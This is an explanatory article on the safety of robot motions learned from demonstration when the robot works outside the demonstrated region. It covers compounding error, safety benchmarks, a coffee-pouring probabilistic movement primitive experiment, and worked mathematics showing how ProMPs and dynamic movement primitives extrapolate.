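# Safety of learned robot motions outside the region where they were demonstrated

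## How a robot learns a motion from demonstrations and how it leaves familiar ground

In learning from demonstration, a person shows a robot how to do a task instead of programming every movement. The person performs the motion a few times, or a few hundred times, a computer fits a model to the recordings, and the robot uses the model to act on its own. The method suits tasks that a person can demonstrate but cannot easily script or write down as a quantity to optimise (Ravichandar, Polydoros and colleagues, 2020, *Recent Advances in Robot Learning from Demonstration*). The recordings cover only some of the situations in which the robot will later work. The robot's behaviour in the others is a safety question, because a robot arm that moves wrongly can break things and hurt people.

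### Recording a motion and fitting a model to it

A demonstration is one recorded performance of a task. Ravichandar and colleagues distinguish three ways of making one. In kinesthetic teaching, a person guides the robot's arm through the motion by hand while the robot's sensors record joint angles and torques. In teleoperation, the person steers the robot with a joystick, a headset or a similar device. In passive observation, the person does the task with their own body, and software must then translate their movements into the robot's. In *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) survey current equipment, including "leader" arms that a working arm copies joint by joint, and handheld grippers with a camera at the wrist, which need no robot during recording. Each demonstration produces a time-stamped series of observations (camera images, joint positions) and the accompanying movements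 or commands.

A computer uses these records to learn a policy, the rule that turns what the robot senses into its next movements. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, adjusts the policy to make the demonstrator's actions as probable as possible, given what the robot sensed at the time. This objective includes no penalty for spilling liquid or moving past the edge of the table, so if the policy avoids the edge, it does so because the demonstrators did.

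Models differ in how much of the motion they compute at once. Some plan the whole trajectory, from start to finish, before the robot moves. Movement primitives, which are compact models of a single motion that adapt to new start, end or intermediate points, usually work this way. One kind, the probabilistic movement primitive (ProMP), represents the motion as a probability distribution over trajectories. Because the planned trajectory is a list of positions, a person or a program can check it in advance and refuse to run it if, for example, the hand would pass below the table top. However, the plan does not account for later changes, such as somebody moving a cup.

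Other policies read the sensors, output a small movement, and read the sensors again. They can respond to the moved cup, but they generate the path only as the robot moves, so nobody can inspect it beforehand. Many current policies fall between these two types. They predict a short "chunk" of actions and carry out part of it without fresh sensor readings, for as long as half a second to a second, according to *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). Engineers call this open-loop execution, and they call acting on fresh readings closed-loop. With chunks, an inspector can check the motion only as far ahead as the current chunk extends.

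### The demonstrated region

Suppose a person teaches a robot arm to pick up a cup by recording one demonstration with the cup at each of eight evenly spaced points on a circle of 20 cm radius. The handle always faces the robot, and the arm always starts from the same pose. The starting positions, object positions and robot states that these recordings cover make up the demonstrated region. Any cup position that appears in none of them is an untrained position. The policy has to interpolate when the cup is between two neighbouring points on the circle, and extrapolate when the cup is beyond the demonstrated positions, for example 40 cm from the centre.

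A cup at the centre of the circle is well inside the outer boundary of the data, so reaching for it counts as interpolation. But it is 20 cm from the nearest demonstration, as far as a cup 40 cm from the centre in line with one of the eight points. Being "inside the data" is therefore a weak assurance. The related terms in-distribution and out-of-distribution (drawn from the same range of situations as the training data, or not) have the same problem, because somebody has to decide how coarsely to define that range.

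Besides position, the region's dimensions include the arm's starting pose, the cup's orientation, the timing and the camera view, and what matters is how they combine. Suppose the handle pointed left whenever the cup stood on the left, and right whenever it stood on the right. No demonstration then resembles a cup on the left with its handle to the right, even though its position and orientation are each familiar. Three settings for each of the five dimensions make 243 combinations. As Gao and colleagues note, a single demonstration covers one object pose. Repeating it in the same setting helps less and less, while variety in objects and surroundings continues to help.

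Some of the ways a robot can leave its training data are easy to overlook. *Static In, Dynamic Out* (2026) deals with policies trained on objects that stand still. When the object moves, an outdated chunk of actions carries the gripper to where the object was, and the next camera image is even further from the training data. *It's Not Just More Demos* (2026) lists visual changes that don't alter the correct motion, such as a different background, new lighting or a cloth under the objects. The number of people near the robot can also differ from the training data. In one set of tests of a policy trained on *HABIT* (2026), a dataset of robots working beside humans, both collisions happened when two people moved at once, while the training data showed only one person with one robot.

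Distance from the data is hard to measure in so many dimensions. *Interactive Diffusion Policy* (Son, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses the policy's own image-processing network to turn each camera view into a list of numbers, then computes the squared distance from the current view to the nearest demonstrated one. It treats values above 10 as unfamiliar. This measure is useful but fallible. In one of the paper's runs, the value fell to 8 while the arm was leaving the demonstrated path, and the robot never finished the task. A small distance also doesn't guarantee that a state is safe. A safe set is the set of states from which engineers expect a policy to finish without violating some stated condition, and it may not match the demonstrated region.

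### Starting outside and drifting outside

A robot can be outside the demonstrated region before it moves if someone has put the cup or the arm in a position the demonstrations didn't cover, so that even its first action is extrapolated from them. This is the main danger for a model that plans the whole trajectory in advance, though a check of the plan might catch it.

A policy that acts step by step can also start in the demonstrated region and drift out of it. A small error moves the hand a few millimetres from any demonstrated position. The policy has less relevant training data there, so its next error is likely to be larger. This process is called compounding error. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, uses the term covariate shift for the resulting mismatch between the training data and the states a running policy encounters.

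In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved an upper bound on the robot's expected number of mistakes that grows with the square of the task's length. Let e be the probability of a wrong action at each step, measured on the states the demonstrator visited, and let T be the number of steps. If mistakes did not affect later steps, a run would contain about e × T of them. But the first mistake may put the robot in a state that no demonstration covers, and in the worst case it then errs at every remaining step. Each of the T steps can start such a sequence with probability e, and each sequence can contain up to T mistakes, so the expected total is at most e × T².

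If e = 0.01 and T = 100, a robot whose mistakes don't compound makes one mistake per run on average. The bound is 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 mistakes, or one at every step, so it guarantees nothing for these values. Realistic bad cases are milder. A robot that never recovered from its first mistake would spend about 37 of its 100 steps in error. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quotes an exact formula for a sequence-prediction problem that gives about 29 mistakes. A policy that is right 99% of the time on familiar states can therefore be wrong for around a third of the run.

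DAgger limits the errors that build up as a learned policy leaves the demonstrated states. It runs the policy, asks the expert for the correct action in every state the policy reached, and retrains on the enlarged dataset. Under the method's assumptions, the total error over a task of T steps then grows in proportion to T instead of T². On a physical robot, this requires letting an unreliable policy reach bad states, which is itself a safety problem.

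The classic bound counts each action as right or wrong, which suits a game with a few buttons. But a robot arm's command is a continuous quantity such as a velocity, and a learned velocity practically never equals the demonstrator's exactly. The error rate e is then 1, and the bound gives no useful limit for any task. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, therefore measured errors by their size and found that they can grow faster than the square of the number of steps. On some tasks, the error during execution grows at least in proportion to 1.05^H times the unavoidable training error, up to a ceiling, where H is the number of steps. Over 100 steps that factor is about 130. The result holds even for machines in which disturbances die out by themselves, and for every learning algorithm that sees only demonstrations and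 returns a "simple" policy, meaning one that is smooth, has no memory, and has no randomness that depends on the state. If disturbances do not die out by themselves, the factor can be 2^H, and no choice of policy helps. Leaving constants aside, a training error of one thousandth then reaches the ceiling in ten steps.

The proof relies on a pair of machines that behave identically along every demonstrated path but respond differently to a sideways nudge. The correction that steadies one destabilises the other. Since no demonstration contains a nudge, the learner has no data to distinguish the two machines, and any simple policy that copies the expert along the path will amplify sideways errors on one of them. In a simulation of this construction, every learned policy did worse than random commands. The error on held-out demonstrations fell throughout training while the error during execution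 rose, so a developer who watched only the training curve would have kept the worse policy.

These are deliberately constructed worst cases, and the same work shows how to avoid some of them. Demonstrations that vary enough around the usual path limit the growth of errors. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that executing actions in chunks prevents exponential error growth on machines that steady themselves, which fairly describes an arm whose low-level controller tracks commanded hand positions. For other machines, they add noise to the expert's actions during recording so that the data include small departures and the corrections to them.

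How much of this matters in practice is in dispute. Zeng and colleagues trained policies to screw a leg onto a simulated table. With 100 demonstrations from a scripted expert, the policy did best when it ran four actions at a time without looking, a sign that compounding error was at work. Between 200 and 1,000 demonstrations, extra data made little difference to the best chunk length. They conclude that chunks help mainly for another reason: human demonstrators act on things that a policy with two frames of memory cannot know, such as how long they have already paused. They suspect that an opposite result by Zhang and colleagues came from a small training set or from an expert that itself succeeded only about 70% of the time. The direct test of compounding error covers a single simulated task, so it settles little about robots in general. It does suggest that compounding error bites hardest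 when demonstrations are few, and the prospect of needing only a few is much of the method's appeal. (One or two have been enough for a robot to pour coffee.)

Outside forces can also push a robot off the path. Son and colleagues trained a pick-and-place policy on 100 demonstrations and added a controller that swerves around approaching obstacles. They then ran ten trials from each of eight poses typical of the moment after a swerve. The policy alone finished the task in 25% of trials. Adding a second model that steered the robot back towards the demonstrations raised this to 63.8%, and to 91.3% once that model's training data included real swerves and human-guided returns. In two sample runs without this model, the robot avoided the obstacle but ended up where its policy was unreliable. In one run the arm then struck the workspace, and in the other it dropped the object.

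### Four outcomes of a run

A rollout is a complete run of a policy, on a robot or in simulation. We distinguish four bad outcomes of a rollout, because a measure that prevents one may have no effect on another. The robot may fail to complete the task. It may spill what it carries or damage something. It may collide with an object, with or without damage. It may harm a person. Several of these can happen in one rollout, and the last three can happen even when the robot completes the task.

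A robot can fail at its task without doing harm. In the table-leg simulation of Zeng and colleagues, a common failure was for the robot to hover over the leg and repeat its alignment until time ran out. Son and colleagues tested a version of their robot that halted near an obstacle. In the sample runs, the obstacle stayed in place, so the arm stood still until the episode timed out, failing the task without touching anyone.

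A robot can complete a task unsafely. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that delivers a cup but tilts it so far that the drink would spill, which a standard benchmark scores as a success. The paper rescores simulated runs of vision-language-action models, large neural policies that map camera images and a written instruction to robot actions. Its rules forbid, among other things, contact forces above 200 newtons, moving an object not involved in the task by more than 5 mm, and tilting a carried object by more than 15° unless the task requires it. Fifteen policies completed over 90% of their tabletop tasks, but 18–28% of their runs broke a rule. In simulated kitchens, 38–56% of successful runs broke one. The benchmarks' tasks were unchanged, so these violations occurred without anyone moving the objects to unusual positions.

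The percentages depend heavily on the rules. A 6 mm nudge to a salt shaker and a 500-newton blow each count as one violation. *SafeManip* (2026), with different rules on the same two families of tasks, found violations in 3–27% of tabletop runs and 29–42% of kitchen runs. In *SafeStage* (2026), whose tasks cover hazards before, during and after the motion, about 71% of successful runs were unsafe. These figures are better evidence that a robot can complete a task unsafely than of how often it would do real damage.

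Task failure and danger are still partly related, however. In *SafeManip*, failed runs carried 1.7 to 7 times the risk of successful ones each time a safety-relevant situation arose, so a policy that fails more often in untrained positions may well be more dangerous there too. *MANIGUARD* (2026) classifies every run by whether it completed the task and whether it broke a rule. It also records how often the robot engaged with the task at all, since an arm that never approaches the cup will not knock it over.

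The simulated scenes that Fan and colleagues scored contain no humans, so assessing harm to people requires separate evidence. A low violation rate in those scenes does not show what the same arm would do with a hand in its path.

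## A robot that pours coffee after one or two demonstrations

A robot arm taught to pour coffee succeeded at only one of ten new positions after one demonstration, but at all ten after a second. Gomez-Gonzalez, Neumann and colleagues (2018), who reported this result in *Adaptation and Robust Learning of Probabilistic Movement Primitives*, warned that a different pair of demonstrations could have led the robot to plan a dangerous movement. They also taught the arm table tennis. They used coffee for the careful test of new positions because a person can place a coffee maker precisely but can't make a ball repeat its flight.

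### The task and the printed sheet

The robot was a Barrett WAM, an arm with seven joints. A person demonstrated the motion by guiding the arm by hand (kinesthetic teaching) while its motors held up its weight. During a run, the control computer read the joint angles and sent motor commands 500 times a second. Four cameras located the coffee maker by tracking a table tennis ball attached to it. The model was a probabilistic movement primitive (ProMP), which the computer adapted so that the motion started from the arm's current pose and reached the coffee maker's measured position.

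The robot prepared the coffee in three movements. It poured beans into a grinder, held a spoon under the grinder's outlet to collect the grounds, and tipped the grounds into the brewing chamber of an Aeropress, a small hand-operated coffee maker. It had to avoid hitting the grinder, the coffee maker and the table. The test of new positions covered only the last movement. For this test the researchers filled the spoon with whole beans, which made success easy to define, and counted a run as successful only if every bean ended up in the chamber.

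The coffee maker stood on a printed sheet of A2 paper, 42 by 59.4 cm, with twenty marked positions. Ten were training positions, where a person could demonstrate the pour. The researchers placed them with Lloyd's algorithm, which spreads points evenly over an area by repeatedly assigning every spot to its nearest point and then moving each point to the middle of the spots assigned to it. The other ten were validation positions, where the robot had to pour without receiving a demonstration. A second algorithm placed these as far as possible from the training positions while still covering the sheet.

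The sheet of paper has roughly 250 cm² for each of the ten training positions, equal to a square with sides of 16 cm. The corners of such a square are 11 cm from its centre, so even the most remote spots on the sheet are only about 11 cm from a training position. The validation positions are therefore hard to reach with one or two demonstrations, but much easier with all ten.

### From one demonstration to two

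The researchers numbered the training positions T1 to T10 and the validation positions V1 to V10, and laid down this procedure:

1. A person demonstrates the pour with the coffee maker at T1, and the computer fits the model.
2. The robot pours at T1, which checks that it can repeat what the person showed it.
3. The robot pours at V1 to V10, without further teaching.
4. The person adds a demonstration at the next training position. The computer refits the model to all the demonstrations so far, and the robot repeats both checks. This continues up to ten demonstrations.

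The full procedure takes 155 pours, 55 at demonstrated positions and 100 at validation positions. Every model is tested at the same ten validation positions, so a change in the score reflects the added demonstration or luck, not an easier test. The researchers also tested the one-demonstration and two-demonstration models at the training positions those models had not yet used.

After a single demonstration at T1, the robot poured cleanly at T1 and at V5, the validation position closest to T1, 10.4 cm away. It spilled at the other nine validation positions and the other nine training positions. The brewing chamber is only a few centimetres wide, so an exact repeat of the demonstrated motion would have missed it at V5. The model had therefore adapted the pour to some extent, but one success does not show how far it can adapt, which may also vary with direction.

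After the demonstration at T2, the robot poured cleanly at all twenty positions, and it continued to do so after further demonstrations. Gomez-Gonzalez and colleagues had expected success to rise slowly as they added data. They took the sudden jump as a sign that the model's built-in assumption, that the joints move independently until there is data to the contrary, suited this task. The jump also came partly because the second demonstration, at another position, gave the model its first example of how the pour should change when the coffee maker moves.

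Most of this success was, strictly speaking, extrapolation. Only positions on the straight line joining T1 and T2 are between them, and the eighteen positions were spread over a rectangle, so most of the untrained positions where the robot succeeded were off that line. The robot covered the sheet well without demonstrations on every side of it. This makes the result more impressive, but it also makes it harder to predict which other pairs would work.

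### The warning about a different pair

Gomez-Gonzalez and colleagues caution that this result does not prove that any two demonstrations are enough. If the robot learned from T1 and T8 instead, they write, it would probably fail to pour in the rest of the area, and the planned movement "might be dangerous to execute". Their reason is that ProMPs, like most methods that assume new situations come from the same distribution as the training data, extrapolate poorly. They did not test this prediction, and they report no planned trajectory from such a model. A survey, *Movement Primitives in Robotics* (2026), lists the same limitation but does not measure the danger. The warning is therefore a widely held view of the method.

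The paper does not specify what the dangerous movement would be, but a collision is the obvious candidate because the robot learned to avoid collisions from its demonstrations alone. It learned to keep the spoon upright until the pour in the same way. A conventional planner would need a collision check and a programmed rule for the spoon. The paper presents learning both behaviors from demonstrations as an advantage, but the robot had no separate rules to follow where those demonstrations were not relevant.

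A later experiment with the same kind of model came closer to testing the warning. Conkey and Hermans (2019), in *Active Learning of Probabilistic Movement Primitives*, had a KUKA arm pick up a power drill that could lie anywhere within reach on a table, pointing in any direction. They compared two ways of choosing 25 demonstrations. One picked the drill's poses at random. The other repeatedly chose the pose furthest from what the existing primitives covered, measuring distance relative to each primitive's spread. They trained ten sets of primitives with each method and used the set with the median coverage score, to guard against a lucky or unlucky draw.

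They then tested both on the same ten random poses. Before each run they watched a simulation of the planned trajectory, and they refused to run any plan that would clearly hit something at speed. With randomly chosen demonstrations, the robot picked up the drill twice and failed three times, and the researchers refused the other five plans. Most of those would have driven the hand into the drill or the table fast enough to risk damage. With guided choice, the robot succeeded six times and again failed three times, and they refused one plan.

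A ProMP can plan a dangerous movement on a real task, and the choice of demonstrations seems to affect how often this happens. Even 25 demonstrations, over twelve times as many as the successful coffee robot had, did not prevent it. But the percentages can't be applied to the coffee task. Picking up a drill in any orientation is harder than tipping a spoon over a chamber, and the robot chose among several primitives instead of adapting one. With ten poses, some of the gap between five refusals and one could also be luck. The T1 and T8 pair remains untested.

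A learned motion can be unsafe even when the robot isn't in a new position. In *One-Shot Learning for Double-Shot Latte Art*, Khan, Hernandez Moreno and Le (2026) recorded one barista pouring a milk heart and had a robot arm reproduce it with the same size of cup. Their baseline fitted the whole pour with one dynamic movement primitive, a model that pulls the motion towards a goal as a spring would while a learned term shapes the path. The resulting motion carried the jug outside the cup during the stroke that forms the pattern, so the researchers judged it unsafe to run with milk. In the 0.7-second move just before that stroke, when no milk should flow, the baseline's typical height error was 61 mm, and it tipped the jug to 59°, whereas the barista had reached only 46°.

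The problem was that a single primitive fitted this move poorly. It spreads its detail evenly over time, and the move took up less than 4% of the demonstration. When Khan and colleagues fitted five phases of the pour separately and slowed down the short move, its height error fell to 19 mm, the tilt matched the barista's, and the robot poured a recognisable heart. They then poured into a larger cup without another demonstration, using a larger recipe and shifting the pattern by 7 mm, a distance they found by trial and adjustment. This shift is far smaller than the 10.4 cm that the coffee robot managed after one demonstration.

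### How much the coffee test covers

The protocol varies the number of demonstrations but keeps the test positions fixed, so it can show where more demonstrations stop helping. The validation positions are deliberately far from the training positions, so a robot can't score well by repeating a demonstration almost unchanged. The rule about stray beans prevents lenient scoring.

But the demonstrations are always added in the same order. Ten training positions make 45 possible pairs, and the procedure tests only T1 with T2. It also tests only one of the ten possible single demonstrations. The results therefore show that this particular pair is enough for this pour on this sheet, but not whether other pairs would be. Since the ten demonstrations already existed, the researchers could have fitted models to the other 44 pairs, including T1 with T8, and inspected the planned trajectories without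 further teaching or moving the arm.

All twenty positions also lie on the sheet, so the test did not cover a coffee maker 5 cm beyond the edge or one on a raised stand. The single tracking ball gives the machine's position but not the direction it faces, so the model could not have adapted to a turned machine. This hardly matters for a round chamber, but it would for a cup with a handle in the way. A robot with a true failure rate well above 10% could still pour cleanly ten times out of ten.

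Pouring coffee is a fairly forgiving task because speed and timing hardly matter. In the same paper, the same arm learned a table tennis stroke, where ball speed and timing do matter, from eight demonstrations and returned about 66% of the balls to the other side of the table. A number of demonstrations that is enough for pouring may be too small for other motions.

Another problem is that the scoring has only one kind of failure. A run in which one bean bounces off the rim is scored the same as one in which the spoon hits the coffee maker and scatters all the beans. If the arm knocked the chamber but every bean still went in, the run would count as a success. Gomez-Gonzalez and colleagues describe the failures after one demonstration as spills and do not report separately whether the arm hit anything. The protocol also has no category for plans that a person refuses to run, as happened with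 half of Conkey and Hermans's random-choice plans.

More recent evaluations make these distinctions. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) recommends that researchers describe each kind of failure and report how often it occurs. In its example, six policies learned to handle a bowl from the same data, and one missed the bowl nine times on its approach while three never did. *SafeManip* has one rule against unsafe contact and another requiring that whatever the robot transfers reaches the intended container. The coffee test checks only the equivalent of the second rule.

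Scoring safety separately from task completion can change which policy looks better. In *MANIGUARD*'s simulated household tasks, some of which forbid spilling, two fine-tuned policies each completed about 32% of the tasks, but one broke a safety rule in 23.8% of its runs and the other in 17.5%. Unlike a plain completion score, the coffee test never counts a spill as a success, but a collision without a spill could still go unnoticed.

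The eighteen spills after one demonstration could also have been used to test whether the model's probabilities indicate where the robot is likely to fail. Gomez Gonzalez (2020) writes in his doctoral thesis, *Real Time Probabilistic Models for Robot Trajectories*, that one attraction of probabilistic models is that they can help find atypical situations in which acting might be dangerous for the robot. A ProMP assigns a probability to each position the spoon might have to reach. If those probabilities had been low at the eighteen positions where the robot spilled and higher at V5, they could have provided a warning before the pour. The coffee experiment does not include this comparison.

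## What a motion model computes for a position it was never shown

The calculation that adapts a ProMP to a new target is short enough to do by hand. It shifts every point of the planned path in proportion to the distance between the new target and the average demonstrated one. It contains no limit at the edge of the demonstrated region, at the table top or at the end of a joint's travel. The same arithmetic let the coffee robot pour where nobody had shown it how, and it is also why a different pair of demonstrations might have been dangerous. Other motion models make other assumptions about untrained positions and go wrong in other ways. (Neural policies don't reduce to a formula of this size.)

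### A motion as a sum of fixed curves

A ProMP describes how a joint moves by adding up a few fixed curves over time, its basis functions, each multiplied by a weight. For the coffee robot, Gomez-Gonzalez and colleagues used five per joint: three bell-shaped bumps, a constant and a straight ramp. If φ₁ to φ₅ are the curves and w₁ to w₅ the weights, the joint's angle at time t is

y(t) = w₁φ₁(t) + w₂φ₂(t) + … + w₅φ₅(t) + noise

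Time is scaled to run from 0 to 1 in every demonstration, whatever its real duration. Since the curves are fixed, five weights describe one joint's motion, and 35 describe the motion of the seven-joint arm.

Each demonstration becomes a list of 35 weights, and the computer fits a Gaussian distribution to these lists. The mean μ represents the average motion. The covariance matrix Σ describes how much each weight varied between demonstrations and which weights varied together, for example whether the elbow bent further whenever the shoulder turned further. Any list of weights drawn from this distribution gives a complete, smooth trajectory.

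To adapt the motion, the computer applies Bayes' theorem. It takes the target y* as if it were an observation of the trajectory at time t, and works out which weights are probable given that observation. This is called conditioning. Paraschos, Daniel and colleagues, in *Using Probabilistic Movement Primitives in Robotics*, give the exact result, which in slightly simplified notation is

L = ΣΦᵀ(ΦΣΦᵀ + R)⁻¹

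new mean = μ + L(y* − Φμ)

new covariance = Σ − LΦΣ

Here Φ holds the values of the basis functions at time t, so Φμ is the average motion's position at that time. R sets how far the motion may miss the target.

The matrix L does not depend on the target y*, so the correction is L times the target's distance from the average, and a target twice as far away moves every point of the path twice as far. If the target specifies a single coordinate and is z standard deviations from the average, no other point on the path moves by more than z of its own standard deviations. A point moves by exactly that much if it is perfectly correlated with the target and R is zero, and by less otherwise.

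So a target within the demonstrated spread keeps the rest of the path within it too. Paraschos and colleagues tested a ProMP on a simulated joint with new end positions or velocities. It stayed inside the demonstrated distribution and closely matched an optimal controller given the same extra targets. This is an advantage for nearby targets, but the limit on how far the rest of the path can shift grows with the target's distance from the mean. A target 18 standard deviations out allows shifts of up to 18 standard deviations everywhere else.

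A combination of targets can also be unusual even when each target is ordinary alone. *Phase Distribution in Probabilistic Movement Primitives* (2022) forces a ProMP through two points that are unlikely to occur in the same movement, and the resulting trajectories do not resemble those in the training set.

### Two demonstrations and a table top

In this invented example, a person records two demonstrations of carrying a cup across a table. In the first, the hand finishes at x = 0.10 m and is 0.20 m above the table at the middle of its path. In the second, it finishes at x = 0.14 m and is 0.23 m above the table at the middle. What height does the model plan for the middle of the path when the hand has to finish at a different position?

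The averages are 0.12 m for the finish and 0.215 m for the height. The finishing positions lie 0.02 m either side of their average, which gives a variance of 0.0004 m². The heights lie 0.015 m either side of theirs, and the larger height goes with the larger x, so the covariance is 0.02 × 0.015 = 0.0003 m². With R set to zero, the relevant entry of L is the covariance divided by the variance, 0.75, and the conditioned mean is

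height = 0.215 + 0.75 × (x − 0.12)

A target at x = 0.13 m gives a planned height of 0.2225 m, which is between the two demonstrated heights. A target at x = −0.25 m gives 0.215 − 0.2775 = −0.0625 m, which would put the hand more than 6 cm below the table top. The planned height reaches zero at about x = −0.17 m, and every target further to the left produces a path through the table.

The person never demonstrated that the hand should travel lower on the left. They may have lifted the cup 3 cm higher the second time by chance, or to clear a saucer. A straight line always fits two points exactly, so the fit can't show whether the difference was accidental or necessary. In either case, the model extends the line as far as the target.

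The coffee robot's model stored joint angles, but the cameras measured the coffee maker's position in space. Gomez-Gonzalez and colleagues therefore added a step in which the computer searches for joint angles that put the spoon at the target while staying as close as possible to the demonstrated ones, and then conditions the model on those angles. Neither this search nor the relation between joint angles and the hand's position is linear. The straight line in the example holds only for the quantities that the model stores, which here are joint angles. When each of the seven joint angles is extrapolated in a straight line, the hand follows a curve, which may miss the table or meet it sooner.

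The whole adaptation took about 0.7 milliseconds on a laptop, which leaves plenty of time to check the plan before a slow motion like this one begins.

### What the prior prevents and what it leaves

A covariance matrix for 35 weights has 630 distinct entries, and two demonstrations supply 70 numbers from which to estimate them. *Movement Primitives in Robotics* accordingly recommends more demonstrations for robots with more joints. Gomez-Gonzalez and colleagues instead used their built-in assumption of independent joints as a prior, to which the computer gives less weight as data accumulate. For N demonstrations, it blends two estimates:

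Σ = [N × (estimate from the data) + N₀ × (the same estimate with all links between joints set to zero)] / (N + N₀)

For 35 weights, the paper's settings give N₀ = 72. With two demonstrations, the model keeps 2/74, or 2.7%, of the correlation between different joints. It keeps 12% with ten demonstrations and half with 72. Within a single joint, the two estimates are identical, so the model keeps all of the correlation between, for example, the elbow's angle halfway through the motion and its angle at the end.

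Suppose that x and height in the cup example were two of the coffee robot's seven joint coordinates. The prior would cut the slope from 0.75 to about 0.02. The target at x = −0.25 m would then give a height of 0.2075 m, well clear of the table, so the prior would prevent a coincidental correlation between two joints from causing a large error. But it would also remove the trend if the trend were real, for example because the cup had to clear a saucer. At x = 0.13 m the height would then be 0.215 m instead of 0.2225 m, and the cup would pass about 7 mm too low.

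The prior does not change any trend within one joint. For example, a joint might end at 0.10 and 0.14 radians in two demonstrations and pass through 0.20 and 0.23 radians halfway. The slope of the halfway angle against the end angle is again 0.75, but this time the model keeps the full slope, so for an end angle of −0.25 radians it still computes a halfway angle of −0.0625 radians. Whether that brings the hand down onto the table depends on the arm's geometry, which the prior does not include.

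The prior also let the coffee robot adjust each joint almost separately, which probably explains much of its success after two demonstrations. Without a prior, the two lists of 35 weights define a single line, and conditioning can only move the whole arm's motion along it. That leaves one adjustable number, so the spoon cannot reach every position on a two-dimensional sheet of paper. With the prior, the joints are nearly independent and each has its own line. This gives seven adjustable numbers, which are enough to reach positions far from the line between the two demonstrated ones.

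By the same reasoning, a pair of demonstrations could be bad if one joint moved almost identically in both. The model would have almost no room to adjust that joint and would have to change the others much more to compensate. Gomez-Gonzalez and colleagues warned about the T1 and T8 pair but do not report whether it has this property.

Correlations between joints are still worth learning where the robot has data. In a simulated test, two of four joints were the sum and difference of the other two, which contradicts the prior as strongly as possible. The estimates still converged on the true values, but the correlations took more demonstrations to learn than the average motion did. In table tennis, a robot using a model that ignored correlations returned about 48% of balls to the other side (90% interval 34–58%), compared with 66% (60–80%) using the model with the prior. With eight demonstrations,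 the model with the prior keeps only a tenth of the correlation, so even a small part of it seems to have helped.

Numerical error is a separate danger. With fewer demonstrations than weights, a covariance matrix estimated without a prior has no inverse. With slightly more, the inverse exists but magnifies small errors. Gomez-Gonzalez and colleagues call such a model dangerous to use directly on a robot. In their comparison, the estimate became numerically stable after about six demonstrations with the prior and about fifty without it. Numerical stability makes the planned path reproducible, but that path can still go through the table.

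Other ways of stabilising the matrix produce different motions when data are scarce. Paraschos and colleagues used a simpler correction, adding a small constant to the diagonal, and tested it on a simulated seven-link arm that had to pass through a set point. With only two demonstrations, the results depended heavily on the size of the constant, and the arm used more forceful commands on average. Beyond about twenty demonstrations, performance hardly improved. The simulated demonstrations came from an optimal controller, so twenty may be too few for human demonstrations, which are less consistent.

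### Why one demonstration cannot show variation

Σ measures how demonstrations differ from their mean. With only one demonstration, the mean is that demonstration, so Σ is zero. In the cup example, the slope would be zero divided by zero. A single recording shows one way to reach one place, but not which parts of the motion should change when the place changes.

The model can still adapt because an engineer has to supply a value for the missing variation. Paraschos and colleagues suggest giving every weight the same small variance, with no correlations. If the target must be hit exactly, the size of this variance cancels out of L, so the basis functions determine the whole adjustment. The path bends around the time of the target, mostly through the basis functions active then, and no joint affects any other. After the first cup demonstration alone, such a model would carry the cup to x =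 −0.25 m at the demonstrated height of 0.20 m. That plan is sensible, but it depends on the engineer's default, which would be wrong for a cup that did need lifting higher.

After one demonstration, the algorithm that Gomez-Gonzalez and colleagues used has only its starting guess and the uncertainty in fitting curves to slightly noisy joint readings. The algorithm's defaults and the arm's geometry therefore produced the adjustment in the coffee robot's single success at an untrained position.

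### The scaling fault in dynamic movement primitives

Dynamic movement primitives (DMPs) do not need variation in the data. They can learn from one demonstration because their equation, a spring's pull towards the goal plus a learned push, already specifies how the motion changes with the goal. In one coordinate, the original version is

τ dv/dt = K(g − x) − Dv + (g − x₀)f(s)

where x and v are position and velocity, x₀ is the start, g the goal, K the strength of the spring, D the damping and τ the duration. The learned function f depends on a clock variable s, which falls from 1 towards 0 during the motion. As s approaches zero the push disappears, and the spring brings the hand to the goal.

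The fault is in the factor (g − x₀), which multiplies the push by the distance between start and goal. Expressing every position as a fraction of that distance removes g from the equation, so in each coordinate the path to a new goal is an enlarged, shrunken or inverted copy of the demonstrated one.

In another invented task, a person picks up a cup, raises it 5 cm above its starting height, and sets it down on a coaster 2 cm higher than where it stood. The robot must then put the cup on a shelf 40 cm above the start. The vertical displacement is 20 times as large, so the model scales the lift by the same factor, and the robot raises the cup 1 m before lowering it to the shelf. If the new place is 2 cm lower than the start, the factor is −1, and the robot pushes the cup 5 cm down into whatever it was standing on. If the start and goal are level, the factor is zero and the cup does not rise.

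*Biologically-inspired dynamical systems for movement generation* (Hoffmann, Pastor and colleagues, 2009) describes these faults and proposes a corrected equation. It adds that when start and goal are close together, a slight change of goal can demand accelerations beyond the robot's limits. The motion the original equation produces also depends on how the engineer orients the coordinate axes. If start and goal share a coordinate, there is no motion in that coordinate. These situations arise in ordinary tasks. A companion paper by Pastor, Hoffmann and colleagues, *Learning and Generalization of Motor Skills by Learning from Demonstration*, points out that the motion of placing an object on a table starts and ends at about the same height, which made the original equation unsuitable for their experiments.

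Their correction takes the distance away from the learned push:

τ dv/dt = K(g − x) − Dv − K(g − x₀)s + Kf(s)

The new third term cancels the spring's pull at the start, when s = 1 and x = x₀, so a distant goal does not jerk the arm into motion. A change of goal now adds a smooth shift to the demonstrated path that grows from zero at the start to the full change at the end. For the shelf 40 cm up, the goal has moved by 38 cm, and the cup rises to at most 5 + 38 = 43 cm. For the place 2 cm below the start, the cup still rises by at least 1 cm before descending.

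*Dynamic Movement Primitives in Robotics* (2021), a tutorial survey, states that this form prevents both over-amplification and mirroring. But Ginesi, Sansonetto and Fiorini (2019), in *Overcoming Some Drawbacks of Dynamic Movement Primitives*, note that it also prevents scaling that would be useful. A 30 cm arch learned over a 1 m movement stays about 30 cm high even when the movement is only 5 cm long. They keep the path in proportion by transforming all of it to fit the new start and goal.

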